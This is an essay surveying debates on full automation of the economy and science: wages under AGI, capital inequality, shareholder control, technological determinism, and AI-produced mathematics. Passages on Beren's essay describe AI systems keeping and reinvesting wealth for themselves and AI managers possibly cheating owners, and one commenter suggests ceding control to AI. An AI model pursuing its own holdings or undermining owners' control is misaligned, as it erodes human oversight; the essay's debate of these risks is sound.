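Auditing might still work fairly well when automated. Human auditors usually check a sample of a company's transactions, and an AI auditor could check all of them. Independence is harder to guarantee. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. An AI auditor would not be influenced by consulting fees, but it could have the same blind spots as the system it audits. Crawford's call for a variety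 of models is meant to address this, but it requires several good models that are really different from each other.

Dismissing an AI could be easier than dismissing a person. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. AI employees would presumably not do the same for their boss. But the board of the battery company would gain little by switching to another model unless that model behaved differently and the directors could tell which was better. If the first model had designed the machines, written the software and kept the records, replacing it might also stop production for months.

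Company directors can also compare their firm's profits and share price with those of its rivals, and the shareholders mostly agree that they want to make money. Humanity would lack both advantages, because the world economy has no rival to compare it with and the billions of people meant to direct it want very different things.

Many owners might not try to govern. Another reader at Roots of Progress expects ownership to work like a 401(k), an American retirement account. People would tell an AI agent to make them an income, choose between a safe income and a high one, and pay little attention to the investments and AI-run start-ups that produced it. They would own part of the technology industry without directing it.

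### Why wages could survive while labour's share disappears

How much people would have to rely on ownership depends partly on whether anyone would still pay them to work. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He defines AGI as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with computing power.

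In his model, people and machines can both contribute to a task, and the amount of it that gets done is

*L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is the human labour spent on the task, *Q* is the computing power spent on it, and *α* is the computing power it takes to match one unit of labour. Restrepo makes two main assumptions. The first is that *α* eventually becomes finite for every task, so that with enough computing power machines can do anything people do. He includes physical work and even therapy, on the grounds that an AI therapist who was always available and knew the patient perfectly could make up for a lack of human warmth. The second assumption is that the total supply of computing power keeps growing without limit.

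Restrepo then divides work according to whether growth depends on it. "Bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep expanding, or else its price rises without limit. "Supplementary" work, such as hospitality or live performance, can stay at the same level without holding back the rest of the economy. Machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. The number of people is limited, so as the rest of the economy grew, any bottleneck work that only people did would become more valuable until it was worth using computing power to do it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

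This puts a ceiling on wages, since no employer would pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Wages also stay above zero. Computing power is still scarce, and every task that a person does frees some of it for another use. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, labour's share of total income is

*H* / (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is now the economy's total computing power and *H* is the amount it would take to replicate everything that people do. If *H* is 100 units and *Q* is also 100, workers receive half of all income. If *Q* grows to 9,900, they receive 1%, although their pay can buy exactly as much as before. As *Q* goes on growing, their share approaches zero.

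Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they did not, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and go back to producing what they used to produce. The argument fails if they have to outbid AI companies for the land or energy they need, although Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of both. Either way, an individual worker's pay can drop overnight if a sudden breakthrough in AI lets machines do the last task that only people with that worker's skills could do.

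The same reasoning applies to research. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work in science, progress depends on the growth of computing power and no longer on the number of scientists. Scientists might still be employed, but research would be fully automated. Restrepo and Crawford disagree here because Crawford's heads of laboratories are necessary only while there is something essential that AI cannot do, as in the "expanding pie" model of research, and Restrepo's first assumption rules that out.

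Restrepo's result describes where the economy ends up, which could take a long time to reach. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even on the lower figure, eight billion brains together have about 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. People's ability to steer technology depends on the leverage that comes with their work. Restrepo points out that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, whereas in his AGI economy hardly anyone would notice. A worker there could earn a decent wage and still have no bargaining power. Most income would go to the owners of computing power, and the model doesn't specify whether that means everyone or a few hundred people.

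### When money can buy talent

Talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and for most of its history Blue Origin had much more money. SpaceX still came to dominate the industry. Exceptionally able people are rare, investors often cannot identify them, and many of them care more about their work than about the highest offer. So able people without money have been able to gain influence by founding a company, making a discovery or leading a movement.

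If AI could do all the work, people without money would find it much harder to gain influence through talent. Anyone who could pay for the computing power could run thousands of copies of the best AI engineer, and a venture capital fund could start a hundred AI-run companies without looking for founders. Money would buy results more reliably than it ever has, and people without it would have little to offer instead. Even if a generous basic income made everyone comfortable, people's influence would depend on what they or their parents had owned when AI took over the work, and ambition would do little to change that.

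In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell uses hammers to illustrate the economics. As long as people have to swing them, each additional hammer is worth less than the last, and the people who can swing them become more valuable. Accumulating capital has therefore tended to raise wages, which has limited how much inequality it could cause on its own. Robots that need no workers remove this limit, because each new robot is nearly as useful as the one before and its income goes to its owner.

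Ownership is already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell, the US coefficient is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. The poorer half of the population holds about half of its wealth in housing, and a house in Kansas City, for example, contributes nothing to making or running AI.

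Some expect the distribution of wealth to freeze. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the argument that everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Trammell expects the gaps to widen instead, because the rich save more and can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small investors. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Small differences in returns compound, so someone who earns 7% a year for fifty years ends up with about 2.6 times as much as someone who starts with the same sum and earns 5%. Today new fortunes partly offset this widening, since many go to founders who did not start out rich. If the founders are AI systems that existing investors own, those fortunes go to the investors.

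Trammell's forecast assumes that governments do little about inequality, which he thinks a steep worldwide tax on capital could keep in check. Politics may also stay open to people without money for longer than business does, since many voters will want a human to represent them. Cowen expects people to insist on debating for themselves where legitimate authority lies, even once AI can debate it better. The argument about capital is strongest as a reason to settle the distribution of ownership early, while most people can still bargain by withholding their work.

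### What owners control

Owning a company gives people influence over technology only if the company does what its owners want. AI could make this easier in one way. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in an early essay on machine labour that machines, land and ideas can be owned and controlled in a way that people cannot. Unlike an employee, an AI system that follows instructions won't leave and take valuable knowledge to a competitor.

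Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that shareholders have little control even now, because they spread their money over many companies and know little about any of them, while managers think about one company all day. Shareholders can prevent the worst abuses but not much else. They would have even less control over AI managers, which would be faster and better informed than human ones and would work in new industries that the owners hardly understood.

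Beren also expects the human share of wealth to shrink. Suppose that in each round of investment people keep 99% of the gains and independent AI systems keep 1%, which they invest for themselves. After *n* rounds, people's share falls to roughly 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. People could still get richer in absolute terms throughout. The human share shrinks this way only if AI systems can keep wealth for themselves. If they always act for a human owner, the wealth one person loses goes to another person.

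A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* made a similar objection. The commenter argued that if people can build AI that is loyal and as capable as any rival, AI managers will have no interests of their own and will use their superior knowledge for the owners. This answers the worry that AI managers might cheat. It helps less when an owner asks for the wrong thing, as the manager of the automated battery company did, because a loyal AI can carry out a mistaken instruction very well.

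Owners also need everyone else to respect their property. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, proposes to secure this by letting AI systems own property too. He argues that they would then depend on the legal order that protects property, and would avoid robbing people because doing so would damage that order. The interview also discusses British settlers in Tasmania, who respected one another's property but took almost the whole island from its Aboriginal inhabitants within about thirty years. Evidently, a property system can serve its members well while excluding others. Assadi's proposal also has a drawback, because it would create the property-owning AI systems that Beren's calculation requires. People might then hold their wealth more securely but own a shrinking share of the total.

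### Who the customers would be

On one view, people who neither worked nor owned much would still buy things, and their purchases alone would keep the economy directed at what humans want. An AI tool has no preference between running and being switched off, so each chain of production has to begin with a person who wants something. A company might need only one to three people to steer its AI systems, but it would need millions of customers. Governments would then have a practical reason, as well as a humane one, to give everybody an income. A commenter at Roots of Progress similarly argues that today's AI has no projects of its own when nobody is telling it what to do, so it cannot be a customer.

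Mao, in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, thinks an economy could do without consumers. Companies could keep selling to one another for as long as their investments earned a return. Mao argues that they could not keep this up in the past because productivity gains came through people. Cars, for example, made other industries more productive mainly by letting people get around. If AI can invent things and spread the benefits across industries, this trade might continue without people as producers or consumers.

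A company can be a customer without having desires. An AI that runs a battery plant buys a foil coater because it has been instructed to make batteries, and the AI that makes foil coaters buys robots for a similar reason. This chain could start with an owner who wants the business to grow as fast as possible, with all profits reinvested in more factories. The whole economy might then start from human wishes, as the first view requires, with ordinary households directing very little of it.

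This could happen without households getting poorer. Consumer spending is now about 70% of the American economy. If it grew by 3% a year and everything else grew by 20%, after twenty years people would be buying 80% more than now, but their spending would be about 10% of the economy. The growth rates are invented, but official statistics would show such a change. Mao suggests watching for a falling share of household consumption, for high unemployment and low inflation during strong growth, and for profits that come increasingly from sales to other businesses.

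Even in a large consumer market, buyers can reject a battery that runs out too soon, but they don't choose between the machines that might make it, and they can't ask for a product they don't know is possible. AI could give them more influence. Crawford imagines someone who wants a corkscrew combined with a lemon zester, has an AI design it, and sends the design to an automated factory. A household could order a home battery the same way, specifying that it must last through a two-day power cut. It would then have more say over its battery than almost any buyer has today, provided it could afford one and knew what to ask for.

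### The English aristocracy as a precedent

Before the Industrial Revolution, English landowners were in roughly the position Crawford has in mind for humanity. They owned most of the capital and left the work to others. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, uses them as a warning in an interview Wiblin recorded in August 2025. The aristocrats had land and political connections, could see what was happening and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but most of the new wealth went to other people. Duvenaud fears that humanity could become a useless head of state, presiding over a machine economy it does not understand. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small share of the income.

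For most of the period, the aristocrats do not seem to have become poorer in absolute terms, though Duvenaud also believed that they ended up somewhat poorer. A history textbook from Macmillan says that individual aristocrats "suffered little in material terms". Around 1850, over half of Britain's cultivated land still belonged to just a few thousand families, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century. The historian Eric Evans finds that the greatest landowners strengthened their position in the first phase of industrialisation, partly at the expense of smaller ones. The serious losses began in the late 1870s, when cheap American grain pushed down farm rents. Parliament then introduced new death duties in 1894 and took away the House of Lords' power to veto laws in 1911.

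So the precedent supports a slow loss of relative power better than it supports a loss of wealth. Commenters on Beren's essay disagree about how well the noble families did. One points out that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replies that this counts only the survivors, since nobles were roughly 2% of Europe's population in the eighteenth century and few of their descendants live off land today. Beren thinks a minor rich person now probably lives better than a powerful lord did several hundred years ago.

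Critics of the comparison also say that the aristocrats' decline was good because most people gained from it. One commenter argues that individual aristocrats often profited from industry and came to accept that other people should have power too. Humanity, the commenter says, could likewise come to see advanced AI systems as people who deserve a share of control. Another commenter calls this surrendering in advance to whoever takes over.

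The reply that most people gained when the British aristocracy lost power applies only partly to AI. In Britain, power passed from a small group of people to a much larger one. If humanity is the aristocracy, there is no larger group of people to take power, so the gain has to be either greater comfort for humans or benefits to the AI systems themselves. Aristocrats could also join the new economy, and many of their sons went into banking or sat on company boards. People could do the same in an AI economy only if Crawford is right that there will be useful positions for them to fill.

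On the other hand, industrialists worked for themselves, while AI systems that follow instructions would work for their owners, as if every mill owner and mill hand in Manchester had worked to make the local duke richer. The duke would surely have kept his fortune, but it is less clear whether he would have had any influence on the design of the looms, because that would have required some knowledge of weaving.

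## The dispute over whether research should be automated completely

People could also refuse to hand research over to AI. Some in the AI industry think a refusal would fail, and that everyone will be better off once research is automated. Some of their critics want people to remain in charge of research even if that delays cures for diseases. The two sides disagree about whether people can prevent full automation and whether they should. History offers some evidence on the first question, though less than either side suggests.

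### Technology as a stream running downhill

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physics and economic incentives have largely settled which technologies people will develop and in what order, because each invention depends on earlier ones. For example, nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses. They compare civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers only delay the water. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

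Their main evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. As a recent example, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

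Barnett and colleagues also point to civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been isolated from each other for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated and terraced their farmland, laid out cities in grids around public squares, used the concept of zero, traded with currency and had officials who collected taxes. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. In the same way, vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved similar eyes.

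Nuclear power and human cloning look like exceptions. In their account, the United States could turn away from nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants did almost the same job for almost the same price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Cloning people would take decades or centuries to give a country any real advantage, so one generation of restraint is little evidence that people can resist a technology that brings quick benefits. They expect AI to bring quick benefits, so they think attempts to hold it back will fail like the American controls on encryption software, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

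They argue that AI will replace workers, not just assist them, using the example of cleaning a room. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a company could send a thousand robots to a thousand rooms without any cleaners. Similarly, a laboratory that needs its scientists to think about every project can run only as many projects as they have time for. A country that accepted this limit would fall behind one that didn't.

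The founders also think full automation is desirable. They expect it to bring cures that greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They think these gains would far outweigh the loss of jobs. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases his support largely on the benefits to people alive today, who would get better medicine and more wealth sooner, rather than on speculation about the distant future.

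### Wheels, concrete and solar panels

The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people who combine philosophy with building technology, published Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a guest post that answers Mechanize point by point. Drago compares the company's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. He thinks Mechanize's view lets people speed up a harmful technology without feeling responsible for it. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works on behalf of individual users.

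Drago's first example is that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts, although the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people can push a wheelbarrow. The ancient Greeks also built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex for roughly 1,500 years. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for even longer. Mechanize could answer that Mexico has wheels today. Drago replies that this confuses invention with diffusion, and that a theory with no time limit can never be shown to be wrong.

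He then gives examples of people steering technology. Renewable energy used to cost more than fossil fuels, but governments subsidised it because of climate change, and it can now compete on price. In AI, Google published the design behind modern language models when it might have earned more by keeping it secret, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with money from donors who expected no return.

Drago also notices that Mechanize's claim gets narrower as the essay goes on. Mechanize first claims that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, but later that only those with quick and overwhelming advantages are unstoppable. If the only way to tell whether an advantage was overwhelming is to see whether people built the technology, no example could count against the theory. This criticism seems right, although Mechanize could answer it by saying in advance which advantages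 count as overwhelming.

Drago is less convincing when he argues that AI that assists people could compete with AI that replaces them. He expects assistive tools to improve faster because they have more customers, who give developers more feedback. But he also relied on AI agents being weak in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. His argument also implies that time is short, because people can pay for tools that keep them competitive only while they still have an income, and he does not promise that the plan will work.

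Drago quotes Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, against the company on whether full automation is desirable. In early 2025 Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. His reasoning relied on shortages of resources such as land and energy, which could also undo Restrepo's more hopeful result about wages. Mechanize expects taxes, investments and charity to support people instead of wages. Drago objects that everyone would then depend on the generosity of whoever controlled the machines.

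### What the history of invention can settle

A list of simultaneous inventions cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to count both. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once. Only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. For American patents, the rate was about 0.02%.

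Clancy uses these figures to estimate how likely it is that someone else will publish an idea a researcher drops. If the chance is 3% each year, the chance that nobody publishes it in 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. The yearly chance may rise as related knowledge accumulates. Even so, the estimate suggests that it would take a long time for someone else to discover many ordinary ideas.

Mechanize's argument is better supported for important ideas. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) uses citation data to look for breakthroughs that served the same function, finds 624 cases of multiple discovery between 1900 and 2020, and concludes that breakthroughs are typically discovered more than once. Such cases are easy to overcount, though. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports a check of 80 highly cited papers that a computer method had flagged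 as possible simultaneous discoveries. Only 34 were independent discoveries. In another 30 cases, the same authors had spread their findings over several publications.

Scientists who lose contact provide a better test, since most simultaneous inventors draw on the same published knowledge. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides received each other's journals more than a year late, and the topics of their papers drifted further apart each year. Clancy also describes how Soviet and American mathematicians developed different fields during the Cold War. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

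This evidence supports a modest form of determinism. Somebody will probably make most of the big discoveries before long, but what people find in the meantime depends on who is working on what. If Mechanize closed tomorrow, another company would probably do similar work. That wouldn't oblige societies to use the results to replace every researcher. For example, scientists have known how to clone mammals for decades, but people have chosen not to clone humans.

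Barnett and colleagues also accept that people can delay a technology, and they want to bring full automation forward because they think the timing matters. But people who can choose to speed it up can also choose to slow it down. We may not be able to infer anything about the year 2500 from thirty years without human cloning, but thirty years without full automation would cover most of a scientist's career.

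### A protest at a conference

Togelius (2025) writes in *Making AI Political* that most people want to matter, which means having skills that others recognise and feeling that society depends on them in some small way. He had made a similar argument about science three weeks earlier in the blog post *Please, don't automate science!*, which describes a panel at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in December 2025. The panellists were discussing how to replace people at every stage of research, and Togelius told them that what they were doing was evil. He said that the room was full of young researchers who loved their work, and that the panel wanted to take away a key source of meaning in their lives.

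Togelius works on AI methods for automating parts of science and welcomes tools that make researchers more productive. He objects only to full automation. A panellist asked whether he would choose the joy of doing science over a cure for cancer and immortality. He answered that people will eventually cure cancer anyway, and that curing it sooner isn't worth giving up control of their own progress. He thinks adding to humanity's knowledge is the most meaningful thing people can do.

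Several people told Togelius afterwards that there would always be something only humans could contribute. Others said full automation was too far off to argue about. He hoped both groups were right but saw no harm in discussing the question early. Both objections have since weakened, as Claude has come to lead more of the research at Anthropic.

Togelius's critics said that automation was coming whether people liked it or not, and he called this view cowardly. He compared AI to a truck that people can steer, while his critics saw it as a train. His comparison assumes that steering is possible, and he admits that he doesn't know exactly how to get AI tools that help researchers without also getting AI that replaces them. The evidence that people can delay technologies supports his position better than the comparison does.

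One panellist suggested that science could survive as a hobby, as chess has. Chess has done well since the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Chess.com had more than 100 million members by the end of 2022. Togelius loves games but doesn't find them as meaningful as advancing knowledge. Chess players mostly want a good game against someone of similar strength, and the existence of stronger computers doesn't spoil that. But researchers usually want to discover something that nobody knows yet, which they can't do if an AI has already discovered it.

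Still, research can be meaningful to people who aren't indispensable. Héroult would have found his method of making aluminium without Hall, but that hardly means Hall wasted his time. Most of the academics in Hagstrom's survey had lost a race to publish and were still doing research. But they could move on to another question and hope to answer it first, and full automation might leave no question that people could hope to answer first.

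Others value research for its effect on the people who do it. Shah argues in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science* that failed experiments and arguments over ambiguous data teach students to think differently, and that this is part of science's value. A serious hobbyist might get some of this benefit too. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that relying on AI for ideas could weaken the motivation that draws young people to research. If fewer of them took advanced degrees, society might also have fewer citizens trained in critical thinking.

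*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues, by contrast, that people do science to understand nature, not as entertainment or performance, and that they should embrace AI that helps. It also raises concerns about researchers who produce papers without understanding them. On this view, someone who came to understand an AI's discovery would still take part in what matters most about science.

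### Building tools and keeping someone accountable

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a way to develop AI tools that help people without building AI that replaces them. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the best humans. He wants governments to prevent companies from combining all three. Developers could still build systems with one or two of these properties, though systems with two would need more careful management. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person but does little else.

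*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, says that controlling such tools would mean keeping people central to what a system does and not delegating important decisions to it. It adds that if a system acts on its own, its developers should be able to state how likely it is to exceed its limits and justify that estimate. Engineers already do this for other equipment that lives depend on. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs could eventually provide such guarantees for AI.

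In science, this would mean giving human physicists and biologists better tools rather than building artificial ones. Aguirre rejects the idea that general AI is inevitable, and points out that humanity has already limited nuclear technology, space weapons and human genetic engineering. Mechanize's founders would probably answer that some of these technologies had substitutes and others would have taken too long to bring benefits.

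The line between tools and replacements may be hard to maintain. Keep The Future Human acknowledges that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Companies have also moved closer to that line since March 2025, and a strict rule might now require them to take back work they have already given to AI agents.

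In *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*, Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026), leaders of two British universities, accept that full automation may be possible in narrow cases but consider it neither realistic nor desirable as a general model. Some of their reasons concern what language models do badly, such as judging whether a problem is worth investigating, and may no longer apply if the models improve. They also argue that a language model cannot be the author of a paper because it cannot answer for the consequences, and this objection could hold for longer. Togelius similarly notes that an AI system has no fear of death or taxes and can't go to jail.

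People can be held accountable for research they didn't do. The head of an airline answers for its safety without flying the planes. A professor could sign off on an AI's results and lose her job if they turned out to be false. The public would have someone to blame, but would be no safer unless she had understood the work well enough to reject it if it was wrong.

### Doing research and deciding where it leads

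The case for human research rests on the value of doing research and the separate value of controlling where it leads. A chemist could spend a happy career testing sodium cells without controlling the research, if an AI chose all her questions and decided what to do with the answers. Members of a citizens' assembly who did no research could still control an automated laboratory if they set its aims and could shut it down.

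Togelius appeals to both values, saying that researchers would lose an activity they love and that humanity must be in charge of its own progress. The loss to researchers would directly affect fairly few people. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, roughly one person in 900. If this were the only problem, a society might treat it like the decline of any other profession and help people find other worthwhile things to do. But the loss of control over progress would affect everyone who takes medicine or uses electricity.

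Aguirre is mainly concerned with control. He leaves open whether humanity will one day choose to build more powerful systems, once it knows how to do so safely. Safety alone would not satisfy Togelius, because a perfectly obedient AI could still take over all the research. Crawford's plan to make humanity the board of directors for the economy has the same limitation, since it might preserve control but wouldn't give the young researchers at NeurIPS anything to discover.

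Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They argue that people should still decide which questions science pursues, even if AI also knew exactly what people valued. They compare this to an election, where a computer that could predict the winner with certainty would not make voting unnecessary, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

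The comparison suits big decisions, such as how much to spend on fusion or dementia research, better than a laboratory's daily choices. Heidari and Mohseni would let people delegate many routine choices. They also admit that scientists and funders now choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. Most people would therefore be defending a power they have hardly ever used, although that could be a reason to start using it.

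The two values overlap because people who control research need enough skill to judge it, and they get much of that skill by doing research. But this may justify keeping only as many human researchers as good control requires, perhaps a few thousand in each major field. Keeping research open to everyone who loves it needs a separate argument.

### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that doing without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is not a safe choice, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill her, but who will die of the disease without it.

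In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everyone at once. If *x* is the probability that it does, building it immediately increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom's more detailed models allow for waiting while safety improves, and some of them favour a delay. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and he doesn't present this as a complete view of ethics. The calculation also leaves out much that living people care about besides the length and quality of their lives, such as whether they have any say in the world they live in.

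The heart patient would be risking her own life, whereas scientists who slowed down a cure to keep their work would be risking other people's. Togelius calls it egoistic for researchers to enjoy inventing AI that leaves the next generation nothing to contribute, but someone with cancer could make the same complaint about him. He answers that people will cure cancer eventually, but that doesn't help a patient with a year to live. Research may be one of the most meaningful things a person can do, but that doesn't justify making someone else die waiting for a cure.

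It is much less clear how many people would die because of human involvement. Many of the 170,000 die of conditions that doctors can already treat, in places where patients can't get the treatment. Partial automation could also speed up medical research a great deal. By Amdahl's formula, if AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would run 20 times faster. The number of deaths due to human involvement therefore depends on how much sooner cures would arrive if people gave up the last 5% as well.

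Research isn't the only thing holding medicine back. Mechanize's founders themselves blame the small size of the world economy in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (2025). Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but few patients benefited until the 1940s, when wartime investment made it possible to grow the mould on a large scale. MRI scanners depended on helium plants, sensitive radio electronics and affordable computers, which other industries developed. The founders conclude that AI should take over work throughout the economy, including medical research. But if factories and supply chains are the main bottleneck, keeping people in charge of research might delay cures by less than the panellist at NeurIPS assumed.

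*Keep The Future Human* concedes that cures will take longer without general AI, which it calls "a real cost". It argues that humanity can wait, because almost everyone will still benefit later, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent. People who die in the meantime will not benefit. But unlike the argument about meaning, this one weighs lives against lives, because a cancer patient could also die in a war that uncontrolled AI had helped to start. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, fears that the AI race could kill him before he reaches 65, and he finds the case for speeding it up abhorrent in the present circumstances. People who think this danger is small will still prefer to hurry.

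Heidari and Mohseni try to limit what is lost by keeping people involved. They would let doctors use a drug that AI discovered as soon as trials showed that it worked, even if nobody could explain why. Doctors used general anaesthetics on that basis for more than a century, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni would also let AI do all of the research if the stakes were exceptional, provided the people affected or their representatives had agreed democratically and the arrangement was public. Scientists would then give priority to understanding the results. People would temporarily stop doing the research but would still decide its purpose. They accept that something would still be lost, because money spent explaining treatments that already work cannot go towards finding new ones.

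The exception could easily become the rule, since patients with almost any fatal disease could reasonably say their need was exceptional. An AI that could do all the research on pancreatic cancer could probably do all the research on batteries too. Societies might still choose to automate medicine first and leave people the fields where delay causes few deaths, such as pure mathematics or Bronze Age history. AI companies have automated research in almost the opposite order. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model, while laboratories that could run physical experiments on their own were still rare.

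## Whether people can understand what AI discovers

Mathematics is the first field in which AI has made important discoveries faster than people can read them. In November 2026 mathematicians confirmed an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, their most famous open problem, within a day of its release, but could not yet explain how it worked. Whether they understood it depends on whether understanding means knowing that a result is true, following each step of the argument, grasping why the result holds, or being able to use it.

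### One sum, understood four ways

The odd numbers, added in order, always make a square: 1 + 3 is 4, 1 + 3 + 5 is 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 16. A schoolchild can know that this always works because a teacher said so. An older pupil can follow a proof. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives

*n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)²,

so the pattern never breaks. The pupil can check every symbol and still have no idea what odd numbers have to do with squares.

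Floor tiles show why adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square number. To make a square of *n* by *n* tiles one tile wider and longer, you add *n* tiles along one side, *n* along an adjacent side and one in the corner. That is 2*n* + 1 tiles, which is the next odd number. A pupil who sees this can also answer questions that the proof didn't cover, such as what happens with even numbers. They form a rectangle one tile longer than it is wide (2 + 4 + 6 = 3 × 4).

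Galileo found that a falling ball covers distances in the ratio 1, 3, 5, 7 in successive seconds, so the total distance grows with the square of the time. An engineer can use this rule to calculate a fall without having seen the proof or the tiles.

Grasping why is the hardest of these to test, because people judge their own grasp poorly. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after they had to write down how the devices worked. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a test that doesn't rely on people's own ratings. As Krenn and Champion explain in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation, as the pupil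 who foresees the rectangles can.

### What mathematicians have got from AI's proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, including those a human reader would take for granted, and a program checks that each one follows. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, points out that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

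The check is therefore worth having, but it covers only the statement in the code, which may not be the one in the paper. According to the blog, as quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 theorems that came with Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Lean has therefore not confirmed the conjecture itself, and OpenAI never claimed that it had. Lean also had a bug, which its developers wrote up in August. Xena describes tests that deal with such worries, but notes that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically. Even knowing that a result is true takes some understanding, because someone has to compare the code with the claim.

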